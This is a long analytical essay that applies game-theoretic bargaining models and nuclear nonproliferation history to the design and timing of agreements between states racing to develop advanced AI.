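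A state that expects its relative position to improve has the most reason to hold out. Fearon quotes a June 1955 memo in which the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles concluded that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. American officials who expect their lead in AI to grow could reason the same way.

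A deadline can speed up talks if the negotiators cannot move it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, they let similar deadlines pass three times. Fearon's model also predicts faster agreement when the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time. A date by which one state expects to pull decisively ahead might act as a deadline, but only if both governments believe in it. It might equally encourage that state to wait.

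Fearon acknowledges that his main result depends on having only two possible agreements. When states can divide the benefits in many ways and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they do not know each other's costs, theory gives no single prediction, and some models still produce long standoffs. Resources such as computing power are easy to divide, which favours a quick deal, but each government would know little about how long the other could keep racing.

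Talks can also fail to become serious because neither side expects a deal to hold. Fearon argues that states then have no reason to bargain hard, so they may avoid talks, sign something vague, or discuss how to make monitoring possible. He finds some evidence of this in Cold War arms control. The superpowers bargained seriously over banning atmospheric nuclear tests, which each could easily detect, and over missile limits once satellites could count launchers. But he thinks that in the 1950s, disagreement over terms mattered more than the difficulty of monitoring.

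### What happens when a rival rejects an offer

A government may hesitate to make an early offer because it fears that a rejection will lead straight to war. In many models, a rejection does lead straight to war because the rival can only accept or fight. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, studied a model in which the rival can also make a counteroffer, and either side can attack in any round.

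Suppose a dissatisfied laggard has 0.1 of the prize now. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning the prize, and fighting would do 0.2 worth of damage to each. Each could then expect 0.3 from a war, so the leader would concede up to 0.7 rather than fight. If δ is the weight the laggard gives to the next round relative to this one, refusing a low offer and asking for 0.7 next time is worth 0.1(1 − δ) + 0.7δ. This is more than 0.3 whenever δ is above one-third. A reasonably patient laggard can therefore answer a low offer with a counteroffer instead of war, even if the leader made that offer because it underestimated the laggard's willingness to fight.

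Leventoğlu and Tarar point to the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco. After several rounds of offers, it settled for much less without fighting. War remains possible in their model even when the laggard is patient, but they think the peaceful outcome is more plausible. The risk of war is greatest when leaders expect to lose office soon, when messages travel slowly, or when the other side is mobilising or finding allies during the talks. They advise mediators to shorten the gaps between rounds and to favour agreements that give both sides some of the gains from avoiding war.

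The model assumes the balance of power stays the same, which may not be true of an AI race. A laggard that is about to become much weaker may have reason to attack before the next round, however patient it is. Slow rounds are therefore far more dangerous during a fast shift in power than in an ordinary dispute.

### When an offer or a demand backfires

Another fear is that giving way once invites further demands. Pericles warned the Athenians of this before their war with Sparta, and the strategist Thomas Schelling raised the same worry about Cold War diplomacy. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) tests the idea in a model in which a state can withdraw its proposal after its rival accepts it, and then ask for more.

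Suppose that the leader has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1, and does not know whether war would cost the laggard 0.1 or 0.3. Either kind of laggard would accept a demand for 0.6 of the prize, but only one with the higher cost would accept a demand for 0.8. If the leader thinks the higher cost is 60% likely, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 from demanding 0.8. It therefore risks war by demanding 0.8, because 0.64 is more than the 0.6 it could get with certainty.

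If the laggard accepts, it reveals that war would cost it 0.3. But 0.8 is already the most that such a laggard will give up, so the leader gains nothing by reopening the deal. Fey and colleagues found that the ability to retract doesn't change the outcome in this case, as long as delay leaves the states worse off. A state can therefore reveal something about itself by accepting an offer without inviting a larger demand.

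This is only partly reassuring for AI. In the model, the leader learns more about its rival, but neither state becomes stronger. A leader that has grown stronger since the agreement has a new reason to reopen it. The model also treats the proposer's costs as common knowledge, so a generous offer cannot make the proposer look weak. In a version of Fearon's model where states do not know each other's costs, those that suffer more without a deal concede sooner. A government that concedes early may therefore reveal that its costs from the race are high.

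A threat can also backfire by leading the rival to arm, find allies or attack first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, cites the American demand in November 1941 that Japan withdraw from China. Japan found the American threat credible, but refused to comply and attacked Pearl Harbor. The same risk can make private threats believable, because a state that cares little about an issue will not want to provoke its rival over it.

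In Trager's numerical example, the target at first sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and the target then backs down 66% of the time. Otherwise, it prepares for war and then starts one. If the other state stays silent, the target's estimate falls to zero and it never backs down.

This can also lead a determined state to say nothing. Trager suggests that if Israel had openly threatened Iraq's Osirak reactor before bombing it in 1981, Iraq would probably have strengthened its air defences instead of conceding. A laggard planning to sabotage a training run has the same reason to keep quiet, since a warning would lead the leader to improve its security. The leader therefore cannot assume that a silent rival is content and wait for a complaint before making an offer.

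### The danger of locking in mistakes

The main objection to an early deal is that governments would be dividing something they do not yet understand. Leaders may give up resources whose value becomes clear only later, or rely on AI advice that they cannot judge. They may also bind successors who have different values. Forethought takes this objection seriously and, as a warning, describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

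States could limit the damage by making a deal that covers only certain resources or by agreeing to review its terms later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But Forethought points out that if one state has become much stronger by the time of the review, it can dictate the new terms. As the date approaches, both states may race to improve their bargaining positions, and the original deal may collapse.

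One way around this is to make a small part of the deal permanent. Suppose the states promise only that the loser will get 1,000 of the 10,000 units. Each state then has an equal chance of getting 9,000 or 1,000 units, which it values as much as a certain 3,000. Without a deal, it valued the gamble at 100 units, so promising the loser a tenth of the total provides more than half the benefit of an even split.

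A smaller promise is also easier to enforce, because the winner gains less by breaking it. With logarithmic values, the laggard needs about a 1% chance of making a breach disastrous, compared with 8% under an even split. With square-root values, it needs about 5% instead of 30%. The deal also suits a leader with up to about a 98% chance of winning, so the states have longer to agree on it. But a guaranteed share is of little use to a state that the winner can still coerce, so the winner would also have to promise restraint.

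### A procedure for timing an offer

1. Estimate what each government thinks its own chances are, since these beliefs decide what it will accept. If neither is nearly certain of winning, propose something close to an even split. If one is, propose a smaller guaranteed share for the loser.
2. Make the guaranteed share the first offer, whether it consists of money, computing power or access to models. Word it so that it protects whichever side loses. Begin work on monitoring at the same time, and do not attach a threat that would give the rival a reason to arm or hide its programme.
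3. Leave open how to divide the rest, especially resources that nobody can yet value. Set dates for reviewing those terms, but keep the guaranteed share in force if a review fails.
4. Invite a counteroffer and keep the rounds short. A deadline helps if the negotiators cannot extend it.
5. If the odds move against the state making the offer, it should consider accepting less equal terms at once instead of waiting for its luck to change.

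A large counter-demand is normal in bargaining and does not show that the timing was wrong. Other signs are more informative:

| Problem | Signs | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The offer is too early | Neither side could detect a breach, and talks produce only vague principles | Concentrate on monitoring and agree on a small guaranteed share first |
| The offer is too late | The leader is almost sure it will win, or the laggard can no longer make a breach costly | Seek a smaller share, and protect any remaining means of retaliation |
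| The rival sees the offer as weakness | It accepts a concession and then asks for more, although the balance of power has not changed, or its officials say the other side cannot afford to keep racing | Keep the existing offer open, but make any further concession depend on one in return |

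## Choosing benefits that keep both sides in the deal

A well-timed offer can still fail if its benefits give one side a reason to leave the deal later. If a leader pays a laggard a single sum to stop developing advanced AI, the laggard can take the money and resume work the next day. If the leader pays in yearly instalments, the laggard has to consider that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to resume. Governments that tried to talk others out of building nuclear weapons faced the same problems, and most of the theory and evidence comes from their experience.

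### Paying a state not to build the bomb

William Spaniel's model in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) shows that strong states can use concessions to get weaker ones to end their nuclear programmes, in deals he calls butter-for-bombs agreements. Spaniel had set out to prove that this diplomacy would fail, because he thought strong states had no reason to bargain with weak ones. He began the work after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept such a deal in 2009.

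In the model, state A might pay, and state B might build nuclear weapons. Each year runs as follows:

1. A offers B a share of whatever the two states dispute.
2. B accepts the offer, goes to war, or starts building weapons at a cost.
3. If B builds, A either attacks at once or lets B finish.
4. If B finishes, it is stronger from the next year on and can demand better terms. If it accepted A's offer instead, both states face the same choices again next year.

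As in the earlier examples, the prize yields 1 a year and states value next year at 90% of this one, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would cost each side 2. B would win with probability 0.3 without nuclear weapons and 0.6 with them, so war is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to B now and would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 once it had the weapons. If A offers B only what B could get by fighting, B receives 0.1 a year without the weapons and 0.4 a year with them. Building them costs 0.9.

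If A offers 0.1, B builds. It gets 0.1 this year and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from later years, minus the 0.9 it spends, for a total of 2.8 instead of the 1 it would get by accepting 0.1 every year. If A offers 0.3 every year, B gets 3 by accepting. It would also get 0.3 + 3.6 − 0.9 = 3 by building, so it has no reason to build. A keeps 7, compared with 0.9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3 if it offered 0.1 and B built. Both states gain because they split the 0.9 that B does not spend on weapons.

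In general, A has to offer B a yearly share of

x = w′ − k(1 − δ)/δ,

where w′ is the yearly share B would get once armed, k is what it costs to build, and δ is the discount factor.

A keeps paying because B can still build. If A cut its offer to 0.1 after five years, B would start building, and A would get 6.3 from then on instead of 7. A single large payment would neither protect B in this way nor stop it from building. Once B has the money, it still gets 1 by staying unarmed and 2.8 by building, so it builds whatever the size of the payment.

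Sometimes A does not need to offer B anything. In this example, B would not build if weapons cost more than 2.7. B would also not build if an attack would cost A less than 0.7, because A would then rather attack than let B finish. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) finds that A makes concessions only when weapons are worth their cost to B and A cannot credibly threaten to stop B by force.

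B does best when it can afford weapons but would rather avoid the cost. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, points out that very cheap weapons would leave A with little reason to offer a deal. In the example, as the cost of building falls towards zero, A's payment rises towards 0.4 a year, which is what an armed B would get anyway.

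### When these deals break down

If such deals are possible, some states must have built nuclear weapons because bargaining failed. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford University, Spaniel (2016) gave two main explanations for this failure.

Another commitment problem can arise if B expects to lose its ability to build. If B's chance to build were to disappear next year, A would cut its payments to 0.1, so staying unarmed would be worth only 0.9 to B from then on. Building now would be worth 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7. Even if A handed over this year's entire yield, B could take it and build anyway.

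Or A may not know how much it would cost B to build weapons. Suppose the cost is either 0.9 or 3. An offer of 0.3 a year would satisfy B either way and leave A with 7. An offer of 0.1 would leave A with 9 if B's cost is 3, but only 6.3 if it is 0.9, because B would then build. A does better with the 0.1 offer if it thinks the chance that B's cost is 0.9 is below about 74%. B may therefore build even though both would have preferred a deal. The same can happen when A does not know how much work B has already done in secret.

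*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that cannot fully observe a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. In this model, slowing the programme or watching it more closely can encourage the rival to pursue weapons.

Other states also have to believe that the state receiving the benefits will keep its side of the deal. In a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, Tristan Volpe argues that a state gains leverage as it gets closer to a nuclear bomb, but also finds it harder to convince others that it will stop in return for benefits. He thinks its bargaining position is best when it first becomes able to produce the uranium or plutonium for a weapon. Similarly, a state that is behind in AI but close to a major advance might have the most to trade and the most trouble persuading others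 that it won't pursue the advance.

Spaniel also tested whether merely being able to build nuclear weapons helps a state get its way. Using records of military disputes between states, he examined whether the target of a threat or use of force responded with force. His measure of nuclear ability comes from *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel, 2020), which estimates each country's underlying proficiency from many observable signs without assuming they are all equally informative. In regressions, he found evidence that targets were less likely to fight back against more proficient states. He also checked whether this relationship reverses at higher levels of proficiency.

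This supports the idea that potential power has value in bargaining, but it is indirect evidence for the deals themselves. Countries able to build a bomb also tend to be rich and well armed, and it is hard to fully separate the effects of wealth and arms from those of nuclear skill. A deal that works may also prevent a dispute, in which case the deal never appears in the data.

### Paying with technology instead of money

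In Spaniel's model, B can always build next year if A stops providing benefits. A laggard in AI may not have that option, because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could solve this problem by sharing knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Stafford and Trager describe the draft as preliminary, so its numerical results deserve more caution than its argument.

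In the model, two states accumulate basic AI discoveries. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI, which takes a number of discoveries that nobody knows in advance. In every later period, the winner gains and the loser suffers.

Under a sharing deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes its research, both go back to acting as they would without a deal, which usually means racing. The leader does not share the final discovery that produces transformative AI.

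If the leader paid the laggard not to race, the technology gap between them would grow. The leader would then fear a race less and pay less to prevent one. The laggard could foresee when payments would stop and would resume racing shortly before then. The leader, foreseeing this, would stop paying even earlier. Because both states can reason backwards like this, they may never make the deal. If the leader shared its technology instead, the laggard would be no further behind after ten years than at the start, so it could still threaten to resume racing.

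Stafford and Trager find that both kinds of deal work in some cases and only payments work in others. Sharing has the advantage when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. Payments can sustain a deal when discoveries are rare, because the laggard expects to be paid for a long time before the leader loses interest.

### Why the gap matters

The laggard's threat to return has to worry the leader, but the laggard must not be so close that it would rather try to win. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state once both have it. Research uses up 1 a period, has a 40% chance of success, and causes each state an expected 0.25 of accident damage. Each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI, in which case the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. The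 states value the next period at 95% of the current one, so a gain of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today.

A laggard with no hope of winning still has reason to research here, because each period of research brings it discoveries worth 0.4 × 0.45 × 19 = 3.4 on average, for 1.25 in costs and damage. The leader would prefer the laggard to stop, but not enough to keep sharing discoveries. By withholding one discovery, the leader avoids losing 0.45 a period, which is worth 8.6 today. If the laggard cannot win, additional accidents in the race that follows reduce the leader's payoff by only about 2.7.

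When the laggard is closer, the leader also risks losing the race, and the difference between winning and losing is 5 a period. The results for this example are:

| Laggard's distance behind | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | No, it has too good a chance of winning | Yes |
| Two discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more discoveries | Yes | No, it has too little to fear from a race |

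If the loser would suffer only 1 a period instead of 4, no gap between the two sides would sustain a deal. The laggard would accept a deal however close it was to the leader, but the leader would never keep one. High stakes can therefore help, because they make the leader more afraid of a race. According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

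The result also depends on how much the smaller advances are worth. A laggard that is far behind gives up without a deal if they are worth little. If they are worth too much, both states want to keep everything they discover and won't cooperate, whatever the gap between them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between a leader and a follower, distinguishes two measures of the gap between them. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up. If the follower is six months behind but progresses twice as fast as the leader did, the calendar lag is six months but the catch-up time is only three. Catch-up time is the better guide to whether the follower's threat to return to the race is serious, and it should include the time the follower would need to restart a paused programme.

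### What happens when cheating is hard to see

Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would expose the research. In some cases the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this refuses to share. In others, transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely to be damaging, so the laggard has no reason to cheat even though the leader cannot check.

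If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard cannot demand something in return for each one. Stafford and Trager instead have the leader hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work, but it is fragile because a leader that goes a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to give, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

They suggest that leaders would usually have little to gain by hiding discoveries, because leaders earn money from discoveries only by putting them into use. That is less reassuring when companies hold back their strongest systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. During that delay, the company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research and widen its lead before rivals noticed.

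The model leaves out attack and sabotage. Under its deal, the laggard must accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first. A laggard may agree because it would probably lose the race anyway, but a state that expects a rival's victory to be ruinous has other choices, as earlier sections described. It would want assurance about what the leader will do after winning, which a supply of older discoveries does not provide.

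The leader may also become less willing to share near the end of the race. Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal technology sharing strategies in dynamic games of R&D*, studied rival firms that can license steps in a research project to each other, and found that firms tend to share less as they get closer to market. A state that relied on shared AI technology could therefore receive less of it just as its worries about the leader's intentions grew.

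### What nuclear deals show about payments and safety

A state that gives up a weapons programme may receive trade, money or technology in return. It may also receive a promise that others will not attack it. Judging these two kinds of benefit separately makes the history of nuclear deals easier to interpret.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for sharing technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with and without the bomb. American intelligence had judged that several of the objectors could build nuclear weapons within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have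 nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

Stafford and Trager read this as support for their model. The superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, while most of the others were far enough away to find help with nuclear energy attractive. But historians disagree about how far the treaty was a trade. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States ratified the treaty without committing itself to help members, and that it shared technology with some states outside it. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann found that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. This is the opposite of what one would expect if suppliers had been rewarding restraint.

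The link between restraint and reward seems to have grown stronger after India's nuclear test in 1974. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, also cited by Stafford and Trager, found that most major suppliers then began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some states to join. American pressure is another explanation for states' restraint. In a roundtable published by the international security forum ISSF, reviewers of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* were convinced that US sanctions had limited the spread of nuclear weapons from the mid-1970s. Access to nuclear technology probably helped bring states into the treaty, but nobody can say how many would have stayed out without it.

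The treaty does not protect its members from attack. Some members felt safe without a bomb because they had an alliance with a nuclear power. The nuclear states also agreed to work towards giving up their own weapons, but the treaty set no deadline, and more than half a century later they still have them. The other members had no way to enforce this part of the bargain.

Ukraine held about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow controlled the means of launching them. Ukraine sent the last of its warheads to Russia in 1996. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help dismantling missiles and silos. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

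The material part of the exchange worked, and Ukraine received the fuel and the help. But Russia broke the promise of safety when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, and Ukraine had already given up the warheads it might have used to punish one. Even so, Ukraine would not necessarily have been safer if it had kept them. It would have needed time and money to gain control of them and maintain them, and it might have faced sanctions or an attack in the meantime.

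Libya agreed in December 2003 to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft flew key parts of the nuclear programme to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. On a simple reading of Spaniel's model, these benefits should have stopped once Libya could no longer easily restart its programme. They probably continued because Western governments and oil companies also gained from the trade, which suggests that benefits can last without the threat of a restart when they enrich the giver too.

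In 2011, NATO bombed the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, as he tried to crush an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Gaddafi had given up his weapons programmes, and although the governments that intervened were responding to the uprising, this mattered little to other rulers. Trade could not reassure leaders who feared for their own survival. North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a way of leaving the country open to invasion.

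The 2015 agreement with Iran came closer to Spaniel's model. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and gave up most of its enriched uranium, but kept some working centrifuges and the skill to expand enrichment again. In exchange, other states lifted sanctions, which they could later restore. Each side could therefore respond if the other stopped complying.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran's threat to resume the restricted work was real, but it did not keep the United States in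 the agreement or bring it back. Spaniel's model treats each state as a single player with steady aims, but a new president may value the same deal differently.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The 2015 nuclear agreement had offered Iran relief from sanctions but no protection from attack, and Israel had never been a party to it. By 2025 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah, which made a strike less risky. A state that keeps the ability to resume a programme gains bargaining power, but it also risks an attack aimed at destroying that ability.

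### Which AI benefits a leader could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States could offer other countries in exchange for limits on their AI development. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much the same, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient considerably stronger. The paper argues that benefits may be enough to persuade states to adopt safety rules, but that China might want a share of power before giving up its most advanced AI work. It acknowledges that the two categories overlap, since a large enough payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

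For AI, the models and the nuclear cases suggest asking whether the leader can stop providing a benefit and, if it does, whether the laggard could still return to the race.

| Benefit | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help the laggard stay able to return? | How might it strengthen the laggard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models over the internet | Yes, immediately | Very little | The laggard could train its own models on the answers or use them in weapons research |
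| Computing power | Yes, if the leader hosts the chips; no, if it has delivered them | Yes, if the laggard holds the chips | The laggard could use the chips for prohibited training |
| A share of revenue | It can stop future payments | Only if the laggard spends the money on its own capacity | The laggard could buy chips or arms |
| Older models and research methods | It can stop future transfers | Yes | The laggard could use them as a starting point for breakout, a rapid return to prohibited development |
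| Safety methods | It can stop future transfers | A little | The laggard could build powerful systems that are more reliable |

Sharing AI models over the internet appeals to a leader because it can monitor how the laggard uses them and cut off access at any time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that the leader could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, or share narrow systems for purposes such as healthcare. But the controls that protect the leader also make access a poor guarantee for the laggard. Like money, access lets the gap between the two sides grow. A laggard that closed its laboratories and came to depend on American models would have little to threaten in response if Washington switched them off.

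A laggard that stops racing could quickly lose its ability to return, because chips become outdated and engineers find other work. If it expects this, it is in the position of Spaniel's state B shortly before losing its chance to build, and may prefer to keep racing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its most advanced work without fully dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The leader could also share older methods on a fixed schedule, and the laggard could keep its chips and researchers busy with permitted work. Inspections would then need to give both states confidence that the permitted work was not a cover for prohibited work.

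Revenue is easier to divide than technology, and it suits the guaranteed share for the loser discussed in the previous section. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a similar idea for companies, which would agree in advance to share very large profits from AI. In its model, competitors can neglect safety to improve their chance of winning. A company that will receive part of the winner's profits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to take risks. The model also includes enmity, which is how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Sharing revenue is unlikely to help much when a government considers the two about equally bad.

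Sharing safety methods is probably the easiest place to begin. The leader benefits if its rival's systems cause fewer accidents, even if the rival later leaves the deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower avoids accidents by using discoveries that the leader has already tested. The IAEA has long helped countries run reactors safely and protect their fuel from theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a scenario in which the follower commits to using the leader's safety research. But few governments would give up a major AI programme for safety methods alone, so a larger deal could start with them but would also need to offer other benefits.

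### Would sharing strengthen the rival?

The nuclear record gives some support to this fear. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that states receiving help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that some critics think the policy of sharing has done more harm than good. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) takes the other side. A country already interested in a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so a link between the two does not prove that the reactor led to the bomb.

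In Spaniel's model, this risk would raise the price of a deal. In the earlier example, A had to pay 0.3 a year when weapons would cost B 0.9. If A's help halved that cost, A would have to pay 0.35. The deal would still be slightly better for A than letting B build, but A's gain would shrink to nothing as the cost of building approached zero. A leader should therefore be most careful about sharing anything that makes the prohibited work much cheaper, such as large numbers of training chips or the weights of its best model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It loses much less by sharing a method its rival would have found within a few months.

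Sharing can also help the leader learn how capable the recipient is. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, asks why states give technical help to countries that might want a bomb. In his model, the help brings the recipient closer to a bomb but also reveals how skilled it is, so the donor can judge more accurately what else to offer, and this information is sometimes worth the risk. An American company that hosted models for Chinese researchers might likewise learn about their skill from how they used the models, although they would have every reason to do their most revealing work elsewhere.

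A leader could also give itself a reason to keep paying by putting valuable resources at risk. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests placing them in escrow with a third party, which would release them to the laggard if the leader broke the agreement. This would help while the leader needed those resources and could not take them back. The post acknowledges that both escrow and a treaty may fail once the leader nears a decisive strategic advantage.

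## Showing peaceful intentions when power is about to shift

A laggard that accepts money or technology still has to guess what the leader will do once it is far ahead. Words alone cannot prove the leader's intentions, so the leader has to do something that a state with worse intentions would refuse to do.

### How a concession can build trust

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A concession then builds trust because only a trustworthy state would make it.

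In the model, a trustworthy state has the preferences of the assurance game and an exploitative state has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own preferences but not its rival's. Trust, t, is the probability that each gives to the other being trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an exploitative state |
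|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a rival that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The states play two rounds. The first round's payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures how much that round matters compared with the second. Cooperating in the first round is the concession. Suppose that trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and exploitative states refuse, and that trustworthy states cooperate in the second round only if both states cooperated in the first.

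A trustworthy state that makes the concession gets 2α + 2 over the two rounds if its rival is also trustworthy, and loses α if its rival is exploitative. If it refuses, it gets α from a trustworthy rival and nothing from an exploitative one. It will therefore make the concession if

t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α ≥ tα.

An exploitative state that refuses gets 2α from a trustworthy rival and nothing afterwards. If it makes the concession to appear trustworthy, it gets α from a trustworthy rival now and 2 by exploiting that rival later, but it loses α if its rival is exploitative too. It will refuse if

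2αt ≥ t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α.

The second inequality simplifies to α ≥ 2t. The first always holds if trust is at least one-half, and otherwise simplifies to α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). So the concession must matter enough that an exploitative state would rather cheat at once, but not so much that a trustworthy state won't risk making it.

If each state thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy, a concession works only if the first round matters between two-thirds as much and twice as much as the second. If each thinks the chance is only 10%, the first round must matter between a fifth and a quarter as much. A concession of the right size works however low trust is, but very suspicious states have to start small and have little room for error.

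Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that such concessions exist in practice. They argue that a concession safe enough for a frightened state to make is also easy enough for a hostile state to copy. Kydd answers that both kinds of state lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the hostile one also gives up a gain by cooperating. A trustworthy state will therefore always accept somewhat more risk than a hostile one.

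Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who persuaded many Western leaders in the late 1980s that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep those forces. But Gorbachev was giving up forces the Soviet Union already had, whereas a state leading in AI would be promising not to misuse power it did not yet have.

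Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game at Purdue University for small sums of money. A computer paired the players at random, gave each a set of preferences and showed them how likely their partner was to be trustworthy. The first round mattered between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

The players broadly behaved as Kydd's theory predicts. Trustworthy players made up fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when that round mattered least, and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had mattered a moderate amount.

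But the players cooperated far less often than the model predicts. When they began with only a one-third chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after a first round of moderate importance. This happened even though Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation. Governments have more time and expertise than the student players, but they also have much more to lose, so one well-chosen concession is unlikely to overcome deep suspicion.

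### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can also reassure a rival by accepting a loss. In the 1990s, Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more. The four ways differ in when the state incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | When does the state pay? | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | AI example |
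|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge not to use AI to threaten another state's survival |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a national centre for testing AI models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Paying every year for a system that tracks how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving a deposit with a third country, which returns it only if the state shows restraint |

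The examples of testing centres and chip tracking come from a 2023 brief that applied the four types to AI, written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They suggest investing in AI models that are easier to interpret as an example of a reducible cost. This might show that a government cares about safety, but it is weaker evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state would also benefit from understanding its own models.

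Many real signals combine several types. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an ally's country. The United States sinks the cost of building the base and pays for its upkeep in instalments. A treaty that opened American data centres to inspectors might combine building costs, yearly running costs and a public promise that the government would be embarrassed to break by expelling the inspectors.

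Quek focused mainly on threats, but an act that makes a threat believable can undermine an attempt to reassure. A government that builds bomb shelters pays now but would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. A rival worried about a surprise attack would find the shelters alarming. Patell and Guest therefore reverse Quek's idea, so that a state recovers its costs by not using its advantage.

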